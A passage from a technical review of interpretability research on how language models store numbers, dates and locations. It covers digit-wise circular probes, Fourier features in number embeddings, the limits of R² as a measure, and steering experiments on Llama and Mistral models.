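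Researchers often use an MLP to check whether a simpler probe fits the network's encoding. When Zhu and colleagues found that an MLP did no better than their linear probe of the logarithm, they concluded that the models encode numbers linearly, or nearly so. This inference is weak because an MLP can miss an encoding that a better-suited probe would find. In Mistral-7B, which both teams studied, Levy and Geva's digit probes recovered most numbers up to 2,000 exactly, although Zhu and colleagues used ten-digit numbers, which were a harder test. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) accordingly treats a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on the accuracy of the network's own representation.

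### An exact number from two imprecise circles

Suppose a network places every whole number n from 0 to 99 on two circles, at angle 2πn/10 on the first and 2πn/100 on the second. The first angle completes a full turn every ten numbers, so it gives the last digit, while the second gives the whole number. If a probe recovers each angle to within 0.1 radian, the error is at most 0.1 × 10/2π ≈ 0.16 in the last digit and 0.1 × 100/2π ≈ 1.6 in the whole number.

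For n = 47, the true angles are 4.398 and 2.953 radians, leaving out whole turns. If the errors are +0.10 and −0.08, the probe gives 4.498 and 2.873, which convert to 7.16 and 45.7. The first result rounds to 7, so the number ends in 7, and the only such number within 1.6 of 45.7 is 47. Rounding the second result alone would give 46.

The same method works at the ends of the range if distances are measured around the circle. For example, the reading from the second circle might be 98.7 when the number is 0. The number's last digit is 0, and the nearest number to 98.7 that ends in 0 is 100, which has the same position on the circle as 0.

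The two circles give the exact number as long as both errors stay below π/10, or 0.314 radian. A larger error on the first circle would shift the last digit by more than a half, and a larger error on the second would shift the number by more than five. With the second circle alone, the error would have to stay below 0.031 radian. If the errors are random and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 radian, the two circles give the right number 99.7% of the time, and the second circle alone gives it 25% of the time.

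Extending the range to 999 requires a third circle, of period 1,000, with the same tolerance of 0.314 radian. A single circle for that range would need an error below 0.0031 radian. Levy and Geva found that a single circle of period 2,000 gave the right number less than 1% of the time. Random angular errors of about 0.13 radian would be enough to produce such a low score, so the coordinates need not have been very poor.

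In the code Levy and Geva describe, the tens circle has ten positions, one for each tens digit, but it tolerates the same angular error. They suggest that models may use digits because digits resist noise. If a network represents a value on a single scale, a 1% error can turn 120 into 121, but a 1% error in each digit changes no digits. Gallistel's five coarse synapses would work on the same principle.

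### Measuring how exact a probe is

Many studies report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's predictions account for. If ȳ is the average true value, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. Because R² compares the errors with the spread of the values, it can be very high when almost every prediction is wrong. Suppose the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 9,999, and a probe's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 50. The variance of the values is about 8.33 million and the variance of the errors is 2,500, so R² is 1 − 2,500/8,330,000, or about 0.9997. Other measures give a very different impression of the same probe:

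| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| R² | 0.9997 |
| Mean absolute error | 40 |
| Share of predictions within 1% of the true value | 61% |
| Share exactly right after rounding | 0.8% |

A prediction rounds to the right number only if its error is below 0.5, which is rare when errors of 50 are typical. The last digit would be right one time in ten, the same as guessing. For 99% of predictions to round correctly, the standard deviation of the errors would have to fall to about 0.19, and R² would then be about five parts in a billion below 1. R² also depends on the range of the values tested. If they ran from 0 to 99, typical errors of 50 would give an R² of about −2, which is worse than always predicting the average.

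Relative error also depends on the range, because the same percentage is a larger margin for a larger number. In this example, a prediction falls within 1% of a true value of 9,000 about 93% of the time, but within 1% of a true value of 100 less than 2% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues' results show the same contrast. They report high R² at every layer, yet fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number. They calculated R² on the logarithms of numbers with two to ten digits. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, a probe that recovered only the number of digits would reach an R² of 0.99 on such data, but only about one in a hundred of its predictions would be within 1%. Their probe's predictions at the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B did cluster by number length, so this is a realistic concern.

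R² can also understate how accurately a network stores a quantity. The two circles in the last example determine every number from 0 to 99. But the best linear probe on their four coordinates has an R² of only 0.61, even when the coordinates have no error, because the number is not a linear function of them.

When a probe predicts a class, such as a number's last digit, researchers report the share of correct predictions, which has to be compared with guessing. Guessing whether a number is odd or even is right half the time, and guessing its last digit is right a tenth of the time. Fu and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's κ, which for equally common classes is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). A κ of 0.85 for the last digit means an accuracy of 86.5%. A score for one digit also overstates how well a probe recovers the whole number. If three digits are each right 92% of the time,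 and their errors are independent, all three are right only 78% of the time.

### Why quantities might be linearly readable

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that a weighted sum of a language model's activations can recover something meaningful. It is not obvious why this should work, since the model's layers are non-linear. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings and lists several counterexamples. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture of language models forces some features into a linear form.

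Saurez and colleagues' argument concerns *transformers*, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token, and every layer adds its output to that list. Two of the operations that use the list are linear, meaning they compute only weighted sums. One transfers information between tokens, and the other, the output layer, scores each possible next token. They assume these properties, and also that the same weights apply at every position in the text.

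A feature f, such as the country a text is about, can occur in several contexts. If one fixed weighted sum of a linear operation's outputs equals some function g(f) in all of them, a linear probe can read g(f) from the activations h₁, h₂, …. The outputs are themselves weighted sums of the activations, so the two steps combine into a single weighted sum, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …. A probe with these weights gives the same result in any two contexts with the same value of f, however much their activations differ in other ways.

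The proof assumes that a linear operation can recover something about the feature, so it does not show that a model must make a year or a distance available to such an operation. The result also depends on g, which could be the year itself, whether the year is before 1800, or the cosine of an angle. The definition allows g to be the same for every value, and then the weighted sum gives no information about the feature. On the first of the two circles, a weighted sum recovers cos(2πn/10) but not n. This is enough for a language model's output layer, which, like a logistic probe, only has to give the right number the highest score.

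Quantities raise a further difficulty because transformers usually rescale the list of activations before using it, by an amount that varies with the context. Saurez and colleagues prove that this rescaling preserves a feature's direction but changes its size. A small change in size hardly matters for recognising that a text is about France, but on a linear scale that starts at zero, a 1% change turns 5,000 into 5,050. An angle on a circle centred at zero stays the same because its sine and cosine change in the same proportion.

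One test of the theory used a small transformer trained to do division modulo 97, where only remainders after dividing by 97 count, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. The model solved about 95% of the validation problems, but a linear probe of the same activations found the answer only about 20% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The probe's low accuracy fits the theory, because no linear operation had to produce the answer. In some training runs the model still arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. The other tests used classes such as countries, animals and emotions, so they provide little evidence about whether a probe can read a year or a length exactly.

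Whether a probe can read a number from a network depends on the training data as well as the architecture. Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer architecture on text in which they had replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common each number was. A logistic probe could no longer recover last digits from the embeddings, even though the embeddings still had a strong component that repeated every ten numbers. Fu and colleagues prove that such a component is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to recover the last digit.

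A simplified version of the proof uses an embedding with a single value, the last digit plus B times the tens digit. If B is 0.01, numbers ending in 7 lie between 7.00 and 7.09, and a probe can easily pick them out. If B is 1, the value is the sum of the digits, so 7, 16, 25 and 34 all have the value 7. The average values for the ten last digits are equally far apart in both cases, which makes the repeating component equally strong. But when B is 1, the variation among numbers with the same last digit hides that component.

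In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain how ordinary text could produce a code that a probe can read. They start with word embeddings learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They assume that how often two years occur near each other, compared with chance, depends only on the number of years between them. For example, 1810 and 1815 would be as strongly linked as 1910 and 1915. If the years are evenly spaced and the embeddings have enough coordinates, the main coordinates are waves that rise and fall with the year. Real text fits the assumption fairly well, and the predicted shapes also match the activations of large language models.

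A linear probe can recover a year from these waves because a weighted sum of slow and fast waves can approximate a straight line. For the numbers 0 to 99, the two circles from the earlier example gave a linear probe an R² of 0.61. Adding circles of periods 50, 33⅓, 25 and 20 raised it to 0.90. Karkada and colleagues found that each faster wave improved a linear probe's estimate of the year. In their theory, faster waves are weaker, so noise should obscure the exact year before it obscures the century.

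The embeddings in this theory come from a table that lists, for each pair of words, how much more often than chance the two occur together. These numbers are much like associative strengths, and none of them is a date. But the numbers for pairs of years fall off regularly with the distance between the years, so together they determine a timeline. A linear probe can therefore recover a year from a network that has learned only associations between words.

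## How language models encode the values of numbers

Written numbers are convenient for studying how language models store quantities, because their values are unambiguous. In early 2024, results from linear probes suggested that models hold only a rough estimate of a number's size. A year later, another kind of probe recovered almost every whole number below 1,000 exactly from the embeddings of several models. Much of the improvement came from using probes that better matched how models encode numbers.

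### Rough sizes and separate digits

Fewer than half of the estimates that Zhu and colleagues obtained came within 1% of the true number, but the estimates reflected more than how many digits it had. To test this, the team drew a random number with the same number of digits for each addition question and trained a probe to predict it from the same activations. The random number was not in the model's input, so the probe could learn only the typical size of a number with that many digits. Probes for the numbers in the question consistently did better.

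The estimates were most accurate in the middle of the network. At the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, they mostly reflected the number's length. They followed the true values closely at layer 10 and were noisier again by layer 30. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number's size from its token count and then refines the estimate.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model stores digits separately. They ran Mistral-7B on 9999 + 1234, saved the activations at one digit of the first number, and pasted them into the same position while the model worked on 5678 + 1234. When they replaced the activations at the 6, the model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. Probes at each digit of a long number could estimate the value of all the digits so far, which at this position would have been 99 instead of 56, but the model's answer changed as if only the 6 had become a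 9.

They also pushed Mistral's activations along the direction that their probe associated with larger answers, and the model gave a larger answer in up to 73% of cases. Any increase counted as a success, so the result links the direction to size but not to an exact value.

Levy and Geva began by examining models' mistakes. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, and most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to output 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, and often not the last one. If a model stored the total on one slightly noisy scale, most of its wrong answers would be close to the right one.

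Comparisons gave a similar result. The model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens did and 8% when the hundreds did. If the model stored numbers on a single noisy scale, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 921.

Levy and Geva fitted a separate circular probe to each digit. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of held-out numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. In Mistral's best layer, they got all 200 test numbers right. Levy and Geva repeated the test with the same numbers written in other bases. Accuracy was no higher than 20% in most of these bases, and was highest in base 5. This is good evidence that the models encode numbers as decimal digits, because a probe that computed the digits from a general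 representation of the value should have done about as well in base 9 as in base 10.

Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a digit code is unsurprising in that model. Llama 3, however, has a single token for each number up to 999, and nothing in the token for 375 indicates that it contains a 7. Without any training on number words, the probes for Llama even identified up to 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty".

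To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva asked it to add zero to a number and moved one of the number's digits to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5. Changing the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An equivalent change along a linear probe's direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore partly influence the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also stores the number in another form, or had already passed it on before the change.

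### Waves in the embedding table

Researchers can also look for such patterns in a model's input embeddings without training a probe. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, examined GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI that has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 520. The first value in each number's embedding, listed in order from 0 to 520, forms a sequence that rises and falls. Fourier analysis breaks such a sequence into waves of different periods. Zhou and colleagues did this for each position in the embedding and added up the strength of the waves at each period.

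The strongest short waves had periods of 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. Each divides ten evenly, so together they form a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does. The wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. Several other models had similar peaks.

The waves seem to come from training on ordinary text. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch only on addition showed no such peaks and got 94.4% of test sums right, while a version first trained on text got 99.7%. The effect was larger in the smaller GPT-2-small, which got only 54% when trained from scratch. It got 100% in all five runs when it was given a text-trained model's embeddings, which were kept fixed during training. These embeddings therefore contain information about numbers that a network can use to compute exact sums.

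Kadlčík and colleagues tested whether a probe could recover the number itself. They studied models from Meta's Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 families, which all have one token for each number from 0 to 999. Their four probes start from x, the embedding of a number:

Linear: prediction = a·x + b

Logarithmic: prediction = exp(a·x + b) − 1

Sinusoidal: score of n = (W_out sₙ) · (W_in x)

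Binary: score of n = (W_out bₙ) · (W_in x)

The linear and logarithmic probes each give one number, which the researchers round to the nearest integer. The sinusoidal and binary probes compute a score for every n from 0 to 999 and choose the n with the highest score. The sinusoidal probe represents n as sₙ, a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at different frequencies, and the binary probe represents n as bₙ, the list of its binary digits. W_in and W_out are tables of weights that convert the embedding and the fixed list to lists of 100 values, so that the probe can compare them. Training adjusts only a, b, W_in and W_out.

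A simplified case shows how the sinusoidal probe can identify a number it has never seen. Suppose that the embeddings are the two circles of periods 10 and 100 described earlier, and that 47 is missing from the probe's training data. From the other numbers, the probe can learn weights that give n the following score when the embedding belongs to m:

score of n = cos(2π(n − m)/10) + cos(2π(n − m)/100)

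For the embedding of 47, this score is 2 for n = 47 and 1.81 for both 46 and 37, so the probe chooses 47 even though no training example had that answer. It succeeds only if the embedding of 47 lies on the waves that pass through the embeddings of the other numbers. Accuracy on held-out numbers therefore measures how well the whole embedding table follows one numerical pattern.

In each of the 20 rounds of testing described earlier, the sinusoidal and binary probes were trained to distinguish 950 numbers but had to choose from all 1,000 in the test. Kadlčík and colleagues also ran two controls, one with random vectors in place of the embeddings and one with the real embeddings shuffled among the numbers. Accuracy was zero in both, so the probes could not have succeeded through their own flexibility.

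With the real embeddings, the sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect for most models and generally did better than the other three probes. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. These numbers are all near the ends of the range, where a held-out number has few neighbours on one side, and this may have made them harder to decode.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception, because its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the sinusoidal probe did badly on them. Yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any other model in the comparison except Phi 4. It must therefore obtain the values in some way the probe does not fit.

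If the embeddings are the source of a model's values, a misread number might also cause arithmetic errors. Kadlčík and colleagues calculated how many of the wrong answers came from problems that included at least one number the sinusoidal probe had misread:

| Model | Additions wrong | Share of these with a misread number | Subtractions wrong | Share of these with a misread number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
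| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The shares tend to be higher in models where the probe misread more numbers. That would happen even if misreading had no effect, because more problems would include a misread number by chance. In Llama 3 1B, misread numbers are linked to errors in addition but not in subtraction. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number that could occur. It appears in 0.4% of all such pairs but in 4.6% of the errors, more than ten times the share expected by chance. The subtractions used numbers up to 999, and 0.6% of the pairs include one of the misread numbers 4, 977 and 999, but these pairs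 account for only 0.39% of the errors.

Kadlčík and colleagues then tried to repair the four embeddings. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted each embedding by gradient descent to fit the probe's pattern better. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions where one of the four numbers was an input or the answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. The model therefore seems to make some use of the pattern the probe detects, although most of the errors remained and the team calls the scale of the experiment anecdotal.

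### A periodic peak without a readable residue

Fu and colleagues, a group that includes several of the researchers behind the GPT-2 study, found the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in older kinds of word embedding. They even found them in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. Nobody could tell from a number's frequency alone whether it ends in 7, so the peaks do not show that a model has learned which numbers are even and which end in 7.

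Their theorem concerns the *residue* of a number, n mod T, which is the remainder when n is divided by T. Let e(n) be the embedding of n, for the N numbers from 0 to N − 1, and let T divide N. The wave with frequency ν has the coefficient

F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

and the squared size of this coefficient is the wave's power. The total power of all waves that repeat every T numbers is

Φ_T = |F(1/T)|² + |F(2/T)|² + … + |F((T − 1)/T)|²

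Numbers can be sorted into T classes by their residue modulo T, and each class has an average embedding. Fu and colleagues prove that the mean squared distance between these class averages and the overall average equals Φ_T / N. The power Φ_T therefore measures how far apart the class averages are, but not how widely the members of each class scatter around their average.

If Φ_T is zero, the class averages are equal. A logistic probe fitted to all the numbers can then do no better than guessing, because its best weights are zero. The paper claims this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. If the even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, but a cut-off at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

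The second half of the theorem says that no amount of power guarantees a readable residue. For any T, however large Φ_T is and however small a margin ε one chooses, there are embeddings from which no linear classifier gets more than a share 1/T + ε of the residues right. To prove this, Fu and colleagues use a general form of the single-value embedding from the earlier example. They write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the residue and m counts the complete blocks of T below n, and define

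e(n) = Ar + Bm

For the last digit, T is 10, so 47 has r = 7 and m = 4. The constant A sets the distance between the class averages, and the power works out as Φ_T = NA²(T² − 1)/12. The constant B does not affect the power, but it determines how the classes overlap. When it is larger than (T − 1)A, sorting the embeddings by size puts the numbers in their ordinary order, and their last digits run from 0 to 9 again and again. A linear classifier can cut this line into at most T intervals and give each interval one label, so the share it gets right is at most

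1/T + (T − 1)/N

For the last digits of 1,000 numbers, this limit is 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

If A is 1 and B is 10, the embedding e(n) is n. A linear probe could then recover every number exactly, without rounding, but it could not classify the last digit. A probe's failure to read a residue therefore doesn't show that the number is missing. This embedding has no visible peak at period 10, because its power falls smoothly from long periods to short ones. The theorem concerns the amount of power at a period, not whether it stands out from the power at nearby periods.

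A clear peak can also mislead, because a probe may still read the feature poorly. Suppose that the embedding is +0.1 for even numbers and −0.1 for odd ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 numbers, the average power at period 2 is 11 times the power at other periods. But even the best cut-off classifies numbers as even or odd correctly only 54% of the time. Fourier analysis can detect the small, regular difference because it pools all the numbers, while a probe has to classify each number separately.

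Fu and colleagues found a real case of this by training networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. One was a transformer. The other two were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary: an LSTM, a design from 1997, and a recent type called Gated DeltaNet. All three had the peaks. A logistic probe of their embeddings gave these values of Cohen's κ, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

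| Source of the values | κ for even or odd | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer. But in the direction that best separated the last digits, its ratio of variance between classes to variance within them was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. This was partly due to the network's design. When the team added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the LSTM's κ rose to 0.85 for even or odd and to 0.39 for the last digit.

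The team also changed what the transformer could learn from the text:

| Change to the training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 0.77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 0.72 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 0.53 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 0.52 |
| No interaction between numbers | 0.45 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 0.41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 0.29 |
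| Each number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The peaks remained after each of these changes. In contrast, removing the information from either the words near each number or the other numbers nearby made the last digit less readable. The transformer thus learned a usable numerical pattern from associations between tokens, much as the theory of Karkada and colleagues would suggest. Changing the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, also lowered κ for the last digit from 0.85 to 0.72.

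Probes can read residues from models trained only on arithmetic, but only if the arithmetic requires them. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into blocks of three digits. Each block of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, and probes read residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When the numbers and their sum each fitted into one token, the probes stayed near chance. With six-digit sums in base 15, the readable residues were instead those modulo 3, 5 and 15, so the moduli depend on the base in which people write the numbers.

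In eight released models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, the linear probes read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. For division by 7, they performed at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where κ was 0.84. Llama 3.2 1B was one of the models at chance, although the sinusoidal probe identified 996 of 1,000 numbers in it. A number determines its remainder, so the information is there, but a linear probe cannot read it in that form.

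### Longer numbers, other notations and later layers

An embedding is only the starting point, and later layers could lose the number's exact value. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tests this in six models, using sentences about times, medical quantities, recipes and arithmetic. The researchers used Kadlčík and colleagues' sinusoidal probe and a new version in which training also adjusts the frequency, size and starting point of each wave. Both were more than 90% accurate on held-out numbers in most cases, and most of the results below 80% came from the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the other middle layers, so the way the model encodes numbers changes little across those layers.

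In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on bare arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary sentences, while probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on both. Many earlier results come from bare numbers or a single type of question, so the probes' accuracy may not carry over to ordinary text.

The evidence is more mixed for numbers that span several tokens. Fu and colleagues probed a middle layer at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. κ was at least 0.98 for the last digit, at least 0.96 for the last two and between 0.88 and 0.99 for the last three. But Llama 3 splits a six-digit number into two blocks of three digits, so the last token already contains the last three digits, and the model need not have combined the blocks. Fu and colleagues report that the last four digits were also readable, which requires information from the earlier block. When Zhu and colleagues probed eight-digit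 numbers one digit at a time, fewer estimates came within 1% as the number grew longer, and Mistral lost less accuracy than the LLaMA-2 models.

Numbers in other notations have received less attention. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used linear probes to predict the logarithms of numbers in ordinary and scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². In Mistral-7B, the median error was 2.3% on artificial questions and 19% on scientific papers. On the artificial questions, a probe trained only on ordinary notation did much worse on scientific notation, with R² falling to 0.56. R² was 0.34 when a probe trained only on scientific notation was tested on ordinary notation.

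These estimates were too coarse to compare numbers within about 15% of each other, where choosing the one with the larger estimate was no better than guessing. A classifier trained on the activations at the end of the question identified the larger number in 93% to 99% of cases across seven models. When asked directly, the same models were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Yuchi and colleagues used only positive exponents in the artificial questions, and Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, so these experiments do not establish an exact code for fractions such as 0.037.

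The strongest evidence for exact values therefore concerns whole numbers from 0 to 999 in models that give each of them its own token. These values are stored in the sense defined at the start, because the weights, rather than the tokens themselves, place 47 between 46 and 48 and give it the same last digit as 57. The weights encode these relationships precisely enough for a probe to locate a number from the pattern of the others. A number such as 12,345 has no embedding of its own, so the model has to assemble its value from several tokens each time it processes the number. For numbers of that length, the probes of Fu and colleagues recover the last digits reliably, while those of Zhu and colleagues recover the overall size only approximately.

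## Dates, places and sizes that language models recall from training

If a language model is asked what year the philosopher Karl Popper was born, the correct answer, 1902, can come only from its weights, so such questions test storage more directly than questions about numbers in the prompt. Researchers can read a rough date or location from a model's activations as it processes a name, but it is harder to establish whether those activations also encode the exact year.

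### From a name to a year

A name usually spans several tokens, which the model must first combine. Earlier research cited in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) indicates that the early and middle layers then add facts about the person or place, typically at the last token of the name. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes at that token became more accurate through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the date in the prompt made little difference, so the model seems to add this information whenever it processes the name.

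Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, probed Llama-2-7B for the year of a person's death. R² was 0.31 on the embedding of the name's last token, 0.52 on the average embedding of all the name's tokens, and 0.78 at layer 24 of 32. This is strong evidence that the layers add information that the separate token embeddings lack.

The model must then pass the year from the name to the position where it writes the answer, and turn it into tokens. In Llama 2, these are four separate digits. There is less evidence for these steps, and it comes from experiments that alter the activations.

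### Coordinates and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names with known locations or dates. They ran each name through the Llama 2 models, recorded the activations at its last token, and fitted a ridge probe. On names held out from training, the probes gave these values of R²:

| Names | Quantity | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,585 places worldwide | coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
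| 29,997 places in the United States | coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 19,838 places in New York City | coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 37,539 historical figures | year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 31,321 songs, films and books | release date, 1950 to 2020 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 28,389 newspaper headlines | publication date, 2010 to 2020 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

These scores do not give the errors in kilometres or years. When Barenholtz repeated the test on Llama-2-7B, half of the predicted death years were off by more than 95 years. The median error was 758 kilometres for places with their own Wikipedia vector, a subset he used for a comparison described below. If deaths are evenly spread through each century, someone who knew only the century of each death and always guessed its middle would have a median error of 25 years.

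The release dates cover a much shorter period. If they were evenly spread over the 70 years, an R² of 0.79 would correspond to a typical error of about nine years, and 0.89 to about seven.

Gurnee and Tegmark also considered whether the model might record only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn each country's average latitude and longitude, and the map would exist only in the probe. To test this, they trained probes with one country held out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 0. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for places in held-out countries. For historical figures, holding out a century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119.

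The probes put the held-out countries in roughly the right direction but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe learns to convert them to degrees.

Barenholtz ran a harder test, holding out each continent in turn. The R² for Llama-2-7B was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always predicting the average. He also divided the death years into five periods and held out each in turn, and R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The median error was 97 years for deaths between 1600 and 1814, where the probe had examples from both earlier and later periods. It was 337 years for deaths from 1815 on, where the probe had to extrapolate from earlier ones. The model's activations therefore do not contain a single straight scale that a probe can learn in one region and apply everywhere else.

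### What word associations already supply

Barenholtz's main objection is that much simpler methods can produce similar maps and timelines. He compared Llama 2 with *static embeddings*, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. For each name, he averaged the static embeddings of its words. He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, trained to predict the words around links to that article and the articles connected to it. These are the results for names that have such a vector:

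| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word embeddings | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

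The article vectors have an advantage, because Barenholtz specified which person or place each name referred to, while a language model has to work this out. Still, the vectors nearly match Llama 2 on dates without processing the name. He concludes that a probe's success is not enough to distinguish a representation of place or time from word associations.

He also found that Llama 2's advantage over word embeddings came mostly from getting the country or century right. Among people who died in the same century, the correlation between predicted and true years was only 0.12. Within countries, it was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But when he removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country and fitted new probes, these correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53, so the original probe had missed some information about where places lie within a country.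 The same procedure for centuries raised the correlation only to 0.13.

Barenholtz did not analyse the release dates, for which a probe orders works from a 70-year span fairly well. The probe might be relying on word associations, since the vocabulary of popular culture changes from decade to decade. That would not rule out a stored quantity, because in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, word associations can together determine a timeline.

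### Shifting a recalled attribute

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested whether such activations affect a model's answers. They asked Llama 2 about well-known people and places, and fitted probes to its answers, including the wrong ones. They used partial least squares, which finds a few directions in which the activations vary together with the answers. For birth years in the 13B model, seven directions gave an R² of 0.91. For death year, population, latitude and longitude, R² was at least 0.79, but for elevation it was only 0.43.

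They then moved the activations along one direction at a time, in five layers about a third of the way through the network, at the end of the name and the tokens next to it. Moving along the fifth birth-year direction changed the answer for Popper as follows, with 1 as the largest shift they tried:

| Shift | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1957 | 1964 | 1968 | 2012 |

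Larger shifts gave later years, but the answer stayed the same over some stretches and jumped by decades at others. Across 100 people, the average rank correlation between the shift and the answer was 0.84. Answers about population changed more erratically. For the German town of Zittau, the first upward step changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and later steps raised it to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps may reflect how the model splits numbers into tokens and how often some numbers, such as the population of the Earth, appear in its training text.

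The shifts also affected answers to other questions. Moving along a birth-year direction changed the answer about the year of death, with an average correlation of 0.68. Some of this effect is expected, since people die within a lifetime of their birth. But in the 7B model, shifts affected other properties almost as much as the intended one, with average correlations of 0.53 for other properties and 0.65 for the intended one. Some directions may therefore represent numerical size in general. The gap was wider in the 13B model, where the correlations were 0.58 for other properties and 0.85 for the intended one.

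Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for a curve in the activations instead of separate straight directions. His probe first finds functions of the year that a weighted sum of the activations can predict. It then estimates each year's average contribution to the activations, and these contributions trace a curve as the year changes. In Llama-2-7B, features along the curve for release dates roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

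Modell tried to change the year the model gave for a song, film or book by adding the target year's point on the curve, multiplied by 100, to the activations at the end of the title. He tested this on 1,400 works, measuring how much probability the model gave to dates within two years of the target. The effect was greatest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. It fell sharply after layer 15 and disappeared from layer 20 on, although probes could still read the date from the title's activations there. By then, the model had probably transferred the date to the tokens where it would write the answer. This supports the transfer step, but does not show how the model converts the date to digits.

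### An exact answer and a rough probe

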